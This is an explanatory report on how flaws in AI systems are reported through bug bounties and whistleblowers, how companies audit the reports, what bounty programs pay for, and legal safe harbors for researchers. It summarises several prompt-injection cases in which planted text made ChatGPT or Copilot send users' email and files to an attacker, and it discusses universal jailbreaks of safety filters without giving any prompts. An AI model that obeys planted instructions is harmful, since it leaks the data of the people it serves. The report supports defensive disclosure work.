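# How Security Flaws in AI Systems Are Reported Through Bug Bounties and Whistleblowers, and How the Reports Are Audited

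## Security flaws in AI systems and the two routes by which they are reported

Companies that build AI systems find some of their security flaws themselves and learn of others from outside researchers and employees. The researchers test a product and send the company a technical finding, often for a reward. The employees tell a manager, a regulator or a journalist what they have seen at work. Two reports about OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, illustrate how much these two kinds of report can differ.

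In September 2026 the security firm Check Point showed how a stranger could read someone's email through ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs code in isolated workspaces, and workspaces that belong to different accounts cannot communicate directly. But they could all store and read data on one internal OpenAI service. An attacker could store instructions there and then get the victim to open a shared conversation that told the victim's ChatGPT to read them. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched data from the victim's Gmail account and sent it to the attacker while answering an ordinary question. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut the service down, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

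NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, describes employees' warnings about OpenAI's security practices and includes no exploit. It relies mainly on five people familiar with those practices, who said that staff had been warning company leaders since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls.

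An OpenAI engineer could have settled Check Point's claim by running the attack, but to settle the employees' claim, someone would have to read the access records and decide how many people should have access.

### Terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone can use to break a security property, such as the confidentiality of data. "Flaw" is a broader term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared reporting form for AI problems, uses it for any conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone meant harm and whether or not harm has happened yet. The paper defines an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

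Anyone who counts cases has to keep these apart. In 2025 the security firm Radware found that Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool for long research tasks, could leak data from a user's Gmail account, and OpenAI patched the flaw (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk*, 2025). The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the same case as *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025). The entry's machine-written summary describes harm the flaw could have caused, so the case is a hazard under the definitions above.

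Both Gmail cases depend on prompt injection, in which text planted in material that an AI system reads makes the system follow an attacker's instructions. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many questions. Jailbreaks are often confused with prompt injections, but the user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. Model weights are the numerical values that determine how a model behaves, so a thief who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model.

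A bug bounty pays outside researchers for valid reports within a published scope, while a vulnerability disclosure program accepts reports under stated rules without promising payment. Either may include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger inside an organization. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law shields the whistleblower from retaliation, depending on what the report contains, who makes it and who receives it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report misconduct.

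### Three places where a flaw can sit

Many flaws in AI products are in ordinary software and accounts. Naraine noted in *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Ready to Pay Hackers for Security Flaws* that in March 2023 a bug in an open-source library showed ChatGPT users other people's chat data. The same bug could have affected a shopping site. A prompt can also trigger such a flaw in the software beneath the model. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an unnoticed path from ChatGPT's isolated code workspace to the public internet, which a single malicious prompt could use to steal a user's messages and files.

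Other flaws are in the model's behavior. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. Developers try to detect planted instructions, train models to rank real instructions above them, or mark for the model which text is only data. All of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. The agency suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", something with legitimate access that an attacker can steer. OpenAI seems to agree that the problem is difficult, since eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* quotes the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". So a company can usually remove a software bug, but it may only be able to make attacks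 on a behavioral flaw rarer and limit what the model can access.

The Gmail leak of September 2026 depended on a fault in a shared service, which let supposedly separate accounts exchange data, and a fault in the model, which acted on text it found there. OpenAI removed the service, but if the company's view of prompt injection is right, the model still tends to act on planted text.

The third location is the company's working practices, including who can open which code, whether anyone reviews changes to internal tools, and what managers do with a warning. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, the enclosed environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their work, and nobody consistently checked the changes. OpenAI said that it now carries out regular reviews. A lapse like this may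 never have produced an identifiable vulnerability, but it raises the chance that one exists unnoticed.

### What outsiders and employees can see

Outside researchers are well placed to prove that an exploit works because they see what an attacker would see. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, send a company's internal data to an outside server without anyone clicking anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an analysis of that vulnerability, explains that the attacker needed only the ability to email an employee, not an account at the company or a way to question Copilot. Microsoft therefore could not have argued that the attack required unrealistic access. But the researchers could examine Microsoft's defenses only by probing them from outside. Outsiders in that position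 do not normally learn whether an engineer had already warned about the design, or who approved it.

Employees are better placed to answer those questions. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90% worked for the organization they reported, and at least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases, and where the researchers could establish an end date, it had typically lasted about three years. They drew the cases from lists of famous whistleblowers, all of whom had been heard, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary employees with complaints. Still, the pattern is of lasting practices that insiders understand, which are very different from a bug that someone finds one day and reports the next. Cortese,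 Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, cite a 2007 figure from an advocacy group, the National Whistleblower Center, that whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud cases in private corporations and professional auditors 19%. The figure is old and concerns fraud, but it also suggests that insiders are well placed to detect wrongdoing.

Employees who report a flaw tend to lack a demonstration of it, and they may not be free to produce one. A bounty gives outsiders permission to attempt certain intrusions, but OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which governs reports by its staff, lists improper system access and bypassing access controls as examples of misconduct. An engineer who opened a colleague's restricted files to prove that the restrictions were weak could be investigated for misconduct.

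The two routes overlap. In July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and, the firm said, reached the company's main code repository. The break-in lends some outside support to the employees' complaint that an intruder could get at sensitive material with relative ease, though it isn't evidence of how managers had handled earlier warnings. Insiders can also report on a product's output, which outsiders could examine too. Cortese and colleagues mention a Microsoft engineer who in 2024 told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that the Copilot Designer image generator was producing violent pictures.

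### How the two routes reached AI companies

Paid bug reports and coordinated disclosure are both older than AI chatbots. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed vulnerability reports between finders and software makers since 1988, and Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its web browser in 1995. Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected parties privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline, gradually became standard practice. On April 11, 2023, a few weeks after the leak of chat data, OpenAI (2023) announced its own bounty program, which offered $200 to $20,000 and used the platform Bugcrowd to handle submissions. Within about a day it had accepted 14 vulnerabilities at an average of $1,287.50, although most payments fell between $200 and $300, according to Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*.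 The rules closely followed those of software bounties. They covered logins, payments and programming interfaces, but excluded the content of prompts and responses unless it had a verifiable security effect on a covered service. OpenAI's reason, quoted by TechTarget, was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". Jailbreaks headed the list of exclusions in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*. According to OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, they remain outside the standing program, apart from occasional private campaigns. The top reward has since risen to $172,000, according to a November 2026 company post that appears in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

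The employees' route became a public issue a year later. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories wrote that AI companies have substantial private information about the adequacy of their protective measures, that confidentiality agreements stop staff from discussing it, and that ordinary whistleblower law helps little because it covers illegal activity and many AI risks are not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. On July 1, one or more anonymous OpenAI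 whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They referred to a formal complaint and asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from approaching regulators (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Grassley (2024), a US senator with a long interest in such agreements, then asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had sought its permission to speak to federal authorities. The dispute was about the freedom to report, not a particular security flaw. OpenAI's 2026 policy allows staff to go to the SEC without notifying the company first.

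### The stages of a report

A report has to go through roughly the same eight stages whichever route it takes, but the work in each stage differs a good deal between the two routes.

| Stage | A researcher's exploit | An employee's claim about a practice |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Check that the report is in scope and detailed enough to test | Record the claim and protect the reporter's identity |
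| Confirmation | Repeat the attack | Compare the claim with access records, documents and other witnesses |
| Severity | Estimate what an attacker could do, and how easily | Estimate what the practice exposes, to whom and for how long |
| Cause | Find the code, setting or model behavior responsible | Find the rule, decision or missing control responsible |
| Repair | Change the software, the model or its access | Change the rule or control and make someone answerable for it |
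| Retest | Repeat the attack and its variants | Check later records to see whether people follow the new rule |
| Notification | Tell users, other affected companies and the public | Tell the reporter, the board and, where the law requires it, a regulator |
| Closure | Record the outcome and the reasons | Record what the evidence supported and what stayed unproved |

EchoLeak is a fairly complete example of how an exploit is reported and fixed. Aim Security built a working demonstration and reported it privately in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April, deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on June 11, the day the researchers published their account. Customers did not need to do anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral's timeline does not list a retest, so it does not show who, if anyone, tried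 variants of the attack against the fix.

OpenAI's policy gives employees a comparable path for reporting suspected misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns it to a team without a conflict of interest, gathers documents and conducts interviews, decides whether someone broke a law or policy, and normally gives the reporter an update within 30 days. If a worker instead raises an "AI safety concern", compliance staff check whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information, and the policy states that this is not a formal investigation. A complaint that too many colleagues can read the code fits neither path very well. If the rules permit the access, nobody has broken them, and a review of who made the decision may not cover whether the decision was safe.

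Triage is the first sorting of reports by scope, validity, duplication and urgency. Pringle reported that on the opening day of OpenAI's bounty, the average time to accept or reject a submission was two hours. An audit is a slower, documented test of the claim against evidence, and it ends in a finding that others can check. For an exploit, the evidence might be the exact version of the product, the inputs, the number of attempts and the results, most of which a good researcher has often already sent in. For a claim about working practices, most of the work is in the audit. An auditor of the repository complaint would need to produce a list of who could open which files on which dates, and to state its source. The Reuters story includes accounts from five unnamed people and OpenAI's reply, but no such list.

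## What AI bug bounties accept and what they pay

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the vulnerability policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025 and found no public reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), not even an email address for security problems. Where a channel exists, its rules largely determine whether the person who reports a flaw gets paid, and companies treat data leaks very differently from jailbreaks.

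### What 264 vendors accept

The researchers took their vendors from nine lists by the market research firm Gartner, covering large models, coding assistants, data science platforms and other AI products. For each vendor, they looked for a security.txt file (a standard file listing a website's security contacts), then searched the main bounty platforms and the web. They found 168 policy documents. Only 48 vendors, 18% of those sampled, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, so the findings about particular types of flaw are based on those 48.

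About 40% of the vendors ran a paid bounty and 16% ran a disclosure program without rewards. Another 21 companies gave only a contact address or something similar. Companies that make the underlying models did better than most, with only 8% lacking a reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that those platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a chatbot on the open internet.

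The counts below show how often policies accepted or excluded some of the flaws they named. Model extraction means stealing a model's architecture or weights, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
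| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors nearly always accept flaws that their policies define by what the attacker gets, such as another customer's data, but they are much less consistent about flaws defined by how the model misbehaves. Piao and colleagues read this as support for fitting AI flaws into existing bounty rules. If an attack leaks customer data, the vendor has the same reason to pay whether the attacker used prompt injection or SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. A researcher with a working prompt injection is therefore probably better off opening the report with the data it exposes than with the prompt.

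The counts are small, and the jailbreak figure of 3 out of 11 covers only the policies that mention jailbreaks. When vendors excluded an AI flaw, the most common reason, given by eight of them, was that it had no demonstrable impact. Seven said that the model was behaving as expected, five said that researchers could not reproduce the problem consistently, and only two said that they could not patch it.

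Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell researchers how to report AI flaws, though they vary in how much help they give. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain in some detail what they want. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or attack types to their existing lists with little explanation. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing. The 115 "silent" vendors accept vulnerability reports without mentioning AI, and the 103 "restrictive" vendors are the 96 with no channel plus seven that refuse AI reports outright. (These totals don't quite fit the rest of the paper, since 46 proactive vendors and seven refusers make 53 companies that mention AI, not 48.)

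The label "restrictive" covers both a startup that has never set up a security contact and Tripadvisor, which told researchers that attacks on its AI systems were ineligible. Some companies fix AI vulnerabilities even though their policies don't mention them. The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, had no such mention in its policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Still, when a policy doesn't mention AI, researchers can't tell whether their reports will be accepted, and someone deciding whether to spend a week testing a product may well pick a different one.

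Rewards are harder to study because few programs publish them. After the researchers removed private programs, unpaid programs and those that reject AI flaws, they had 33 bounties with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty of these used one price scale for all vulnerabilities. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine offered more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four offered less. No company's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a traditional one. These are advertised prices, so they are only weak evidence of what bug hunters earn.

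### Programs at particular companies

OpenAI previously offered only an unpaid channel for AI problems that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. In March 2026 it opened the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays for some of these problems. By then, its older Security Bug Bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

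The Safety program mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing the web. OpenAI pays for reports of attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also pays for reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and of ways around account bans or controls against automated use. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that an attacker must be able to cause material harm with the flaw and that there must be clear steps for addressing it. OpenAI told researchers that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

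When the second program opened, the top reward was $7,500 for Safety and $100,000 for Security, according to Quinn, writing for the news site Digit. The Gmail leak that Check Point demonstrated in September 2026 had elements of both. Supposedly separate accounts could exchange data through a shared service, which sounds like a Security matter, but ChatGPT also obeyed planted text, which the Safety program covers. Under the March figures, the maximum reward for reporting the attack as a failure of account isolation would have been about 13 times the maximum for reporting it as prompt injection. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the programs, which should limit the harm from choosing the wrong one.

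Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also separates software flaws from model behavior. Its technical bounty covers infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which the company asks researchers to report by email. In May 2026, Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure program to new submissions and directed researchers to the paid bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

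Anthropic buys jailbreaks through a separate program that researchers must apply to join. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. Accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its filters in place. They must extract detailed answers across those questions, and Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers. The top reward rose from $15,000 in a round announced in 2024 to $25,000 in the 2025 round described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

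Google (2023) published a table of AI attack scenarios for its reward program and tied payment to the severity of the attack and the type of target. Some of its exclusions depend on what the attacker gains. Google would not pay for reports of an AI product being used to do harm that other tools already make possible, such as answering a harmful question when the answer is already online. It also excluded model extraction if the copy was imprecise or the model was not confidential. By the time of Piao and colleagues' study, Google also had a dedicated channel for abuse problems.

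Of the vendors in the same study, Microsoft had made the most AI-specific changes to its policy, mostly to its rewards and the criteria for them. It also published a separate severity table for AI flaws and defined some of those flaws precisely. For instance, it defines an adversarial perturbation as an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which gives researchers something to test against.

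Mozilla's 0DIN program is unusual because it pays for reports of flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards that start at $500 and reach $15,000 for severe findings. If an attacker can read, write or execute something through an application, 0DIN classifies the finding as an application flaw. It pays $1,000 to $5,000 for flaws that make an application disclose data it shouldn't. If the attack changes only what the model outputs, 0DIN classifies it as a jailbreak, under a separate category for models. The models in scope include ones from Google, Meta, IBM and Apple, but 0DIN sets exceptions for individual products. For example, it does not accept jailbreaks about illicit substances for Claude for Chrome or jailbreaks about copyright for IBM's Granite.

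The table compares five of these programs.

| Program | What it pays for | Jailbreaks | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Software vulnerabilities, including access beyond a user's permissions | Excluded | $100,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, exposed company information, evaded account controls | Excluded | $7,500 (March 2026) |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Defeat of a set biology challenge | Universal only, from accepted applicants | $50,000 |
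| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Detailed answers to set biological questions | Universal only, from accepted applicants | $35,000 |
| 0DIN | Flaws in other companies' models and applications | Accepted, with exceptions for some models | $15,000 |

### How $100,000 becomes $172,000

In November 2026 OpenAI announced larger rewards for its Security program, and news coverage led with a figure of $172,000, which includes bonuses. The most OpenAI will pay before bonuses is still $100,000, for what it calls an exceptional critical finding (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

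Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that OpenAI multiplies the base reward by 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report. Together, these raise a $100,000 reward to $149,500. OpenAI's example ends at $171,925 for a researcher on a loyalty tier named "31337", which implies that the tier multiplies the reward by another 1.15. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the sum is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid it to anyone.

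Rewards rose more for flaws below the exceptional level. A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. In an OpenAI example reported by Clubic, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is the $30,000 base after the same three multipliers, and the base alone is about 4.6 times the old reward. Across medium, high and critical findings, the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up awards from the previous 30 days.

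A program's maximum award is a poor guide to what a researcher is likely to be paid. Punto Informatico describes a flaw that exposes users' messages as an exceptional finding that could already earn up to $100,000, but it also reports that Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a vulnerability that let someone read private chats. Perhaps that attack was hard to carry out or exposed few people, either of which would lower its severity. Even so, the gap is a good reason to judge a program more by its typical awards, which companies seldom publish, than by its maximum.

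The bonuses also affect what researchers choose to do. The quality multiplier rewards reliable demonstrations, which help engineers isolate the bug and see its impact. The bonus pools for new features draw testers to code that few outsiders have examined. Under the loyalty tiers, a newcomer earns less than a returning researcher for an identical finding and an equally good report.

### The GPT-5.5 bio bounty, step by step

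OpenAI's private jailbreak campaigns work differently from its public programs. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), researchers could apply from April 23 to June 22, 2026. OpenAI invited a vetted list of biology red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) and also considered new applicants. Everyone it accepted had to keep their prompts and findings confidential.

The participants could test GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a version of OpenAI's coding tool. They had to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The prompt had to work from a clean chat, so participants could not gradually overcome the model's refusals over a long conversation.

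OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that worked on all five questions. It said it might pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its discretion, which would presumably cover a prompt that worked on four questions or a set of prompts that each worked on one. OpenAI did not promise to pay a second researcher who found a different prompt that worked on all five. Anthropic's terms are more generous here because they offer a reward for each novel universal jailbreak.

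OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry, plus $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. A five-question test is easier to pass, but passing it is weaker evidence that the prompt is universal, because a prompt could work on five questions and fail on the next twenty.

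On July 9, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 and turned the campaign into an ongoing private program. The higher amount applied to GPT-5.5 until its testing ended on July 27, and after that only GPT-5.6 was in scope. OpenAI later set a lower base reward, $30,000, for an ordinary critical vulnerability in ChatGPT.

### Should bounties exclude jailbreaks?

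Google says it excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session", as quoted by Piao and colleagues. This is a good argument for most jailbreaks. Someone who tricks a chatbot into using rude language has not taken anything from another account, and nobody else has to read the result. Piao and colleagues note, by comparison, that nobody expects a spell-checker's maker to stop it from correcting abusive messages. But the argument assumes that a flaw can hurt only the product's users. If a model gives someone detailed help with a biological weapon, the potential victims may never have used the product.

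Companies also argue that jailbreaks have no discrete fix. OpenAI gave this reason for excluding model safety issues from its first bounty, and Google told researchers that fully mitigating jailbreaks might be infeasible. They are probably right, but this can't fully explain the exclusion, because OpenAI takes the same view of prompt injection and its Safety program still pays for reports of it.

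A partial fix can also help a lot. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. These are the company's own figures, and an attacker who can keep trying may still get through. Examples of attacks that still work should help engineers make further progress.

The lack of a discrete fix does make jailbreak bounties harder to run. A company that pays for a software bug can repair the code and refuse later reports of the same bug, but with jailbreaks, someone has to decide whether a reworded prompt is a new finding. In the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first success. Anthropic requires each jailbreak to be novel and decides for itself which ones are.

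Another objection is that jailbreaks are so easy to find that a company could never finish paying for them all. The 86% figure supports this for models without extra filters, but universal jailbreaks of a well-defended system seem to be much rarer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty in which 183 active participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the filters, to answer ten forbidden queries. They spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months trying for a $15,000 reward, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. The test covered only one prototype guarding a narrow set of subjects, and Anthropic later wrote only that the filters "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks.

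The main argument for paying for universal jailbreaks is that they defeat a safeguard that many people depend on. Anthropic considers them the most dangerous kind of jailbreak because one strategy works across many queries. Once someone publishes a prompt, people with no skill at breaking models can copy it, which makes a universal jailbreak more like a software exploit than one user's odd conversation.

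There is a strong case for excluding ordinary jailbreaks from bounties, but a weak one for excluding universal jailbreaks on dangerous subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic have more or less accepted this by paying for universal jailbreaks on such subjects in private. Vendors don't have to ignore the problems they won't pay for. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident data lean toward newsworthy cases. Piao and colleagues don't argue that bounties should cover all these problems, but they recommend that vendors at least provide a way to report them and track the trends.

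Who can get paid for a universal jailbreak, and on which subjects, remains in dispute. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs concentrate on biology and admit only people they have accepted. An outside researcher who finds a universal jailbreak for writing malicious software, for example, can email Anthropic or hope that OpenAI makes a case-by-case exception. 0DIN might buy the finding, but Mozilla cannot repair another company's model. The companies have decent reasons to restrict the biology tests, because the questions are sensitive and a successful answer could itself be dangerous. Those reasons apply less to a prompt that an outsider has already found. A company could accept the prompt through a public form, run it against the private questions itself, and pay if it works.

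## Legal protection, confidentiality and testing rules for outside researchers

A company's bounty rules determine which flaws it will pay for and, often, whether a researcher had permission to look for them. Whistleblower laws mainly protect workers, so outsiders who test an AI product usually have to rely on the company's promises for protection.

### How a test can get a researcher into trouble

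In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization, and in some cases it lets victims sue. A researcher who opens a stranger's ChatGPT conversation to prove that accounts aren't properly separated could break this law, even with good motives. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It is unclear how that applies to someone who defeats a model's safety filters. HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programs for other companies, cites a call by a chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee to extend the existing exemption for security research to AI safety.

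The most immediate problem is that providers' terms of use generally forbid attempts to get harmful output, so testing for jailbreaks violates them. The company can then close the researcher's account without going to court, which also stops the researcher from checking whether a fix works. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers had lost accounts at many companies, and that some also worry about their chances of working at those companies later.

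In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would stop bringing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Someone who shows that a chatbot gives discriminatory answers, for example, may not have found a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers.

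### What a safe harbor can and cannot promise

*Safe Harbor*, a template from the disclose.io project, addresses all three risks. A company that adopts it declares that research under its policy is authorized under anti-hacking laws, promises not to bring claims against researchers for circumventing technical controls, and exempts them from terms of use that would interfere with their work. OpenAI based its bounty policy on disclose.io's terms. The declaration of authorization is probably the most valuable part, because anti-hacking law depends heavily on whether a system's owner allowed the access. The declaration may help a researcher even in a dispute with someone other than the company.

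A company can only make promises about its own conduct. GitHub, the code-hosting service, promises not to take legal action or notify law enforcement over accidental or good-faith violations of its policy, but a prosecutor who hears of the research some other way can still bring a case. To reduce the risk from third parties, GitHub notifies the researcher before it shares details of a report with another affected company, and first gets that company's commitment not to sue. It shares the researcher's identity only with written permission.

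The third-party problem is worse for AI agents because they often connect to services run by other companies. The Check Point attack on ChatGPT ended with data leaving a Gmail account. OpenAI could authorize the part of such a test on its own systems, but not access to Google's. It therefore requires people who test risks from MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to follow any third party's terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems run by contractors, even if they use an Anthropic web address.

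Researchers who make threats normally lose safe harbor protection. OpenAI denies it to anyone who uses extortion or threats to get a response, and Anthropic requires researchers to disclose unconditionally, so they cannot demand payment before sharing the details. These conditions are reasonable, since a safe harbor without them would protect blackmailers.

Some of Anthropic's other conditions are harder to defend. Anthropic decides, in its "sole determination", whether a researcher acted in good faith. It generally presumes good faith if the researcher follows a list of rules, but one of those rules is to comply with all applicable laws. Researchers want a safe harbor largely because they are unsure what the law allows.

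HackerOne's standard is stricter for companies. A company that adopts it should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common practice in security research. HackerOne does not name anyone to settle a remaining dispute.

### The campaign for an AI safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., March 2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if researchers followed established disclosure practices, and a technical safe harbor would protect researchers from losing their accounts. The paper's most important condition for the legal safe harbor was that companies should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had this discretion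 at the time, and Anthropic still had it under its bounty policy of May 2026.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. The campaign behind it also produced *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which HackerOne lists among the recommendations behind its own AI policy. According to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), the work began with legal protection and then widened to the disclosure of safety problems as well as security vulnerabilities. After a trial with hundreds of testers at the hacker conference DEF CON, the researchers set out the infrastructure and practices that outside reporting would need. They have since built a demonstration version of FLARE-AI, their shared reporting form.

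On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which covers tests of model behavior such as attempts to bypass safeguards. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. The safe harbor applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls. The exemption from restrictive terms partly meets the 2024 proposal for a technical safe harbor, although HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention account suspensions.

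The announcement did not name any adopters either. HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers conventional security research, is on by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older safe harbor in 171 of the 590 programs visible to pwnkit's account, or 29%. pwnkit, which makes an automated testing tool, did not count how many programs had adopted the AI version.

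OpenAI has made one of the clearest promises among large developers to protect people who test its models. The November 2025 version of its bounty rules extends safe harbor to research on model issues, even though the program doesn't pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic's disclosure policy offers safe harbor for research but excludes adversarial testing of its models. The company welcomes jailbreak reports by email but doesn't clearly promise legal protection to the people who send them. Microsoft applies its general bounty safe harbor to its AI bounty. IBM (2025) protects good-faith research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not cover a test for harmful output.

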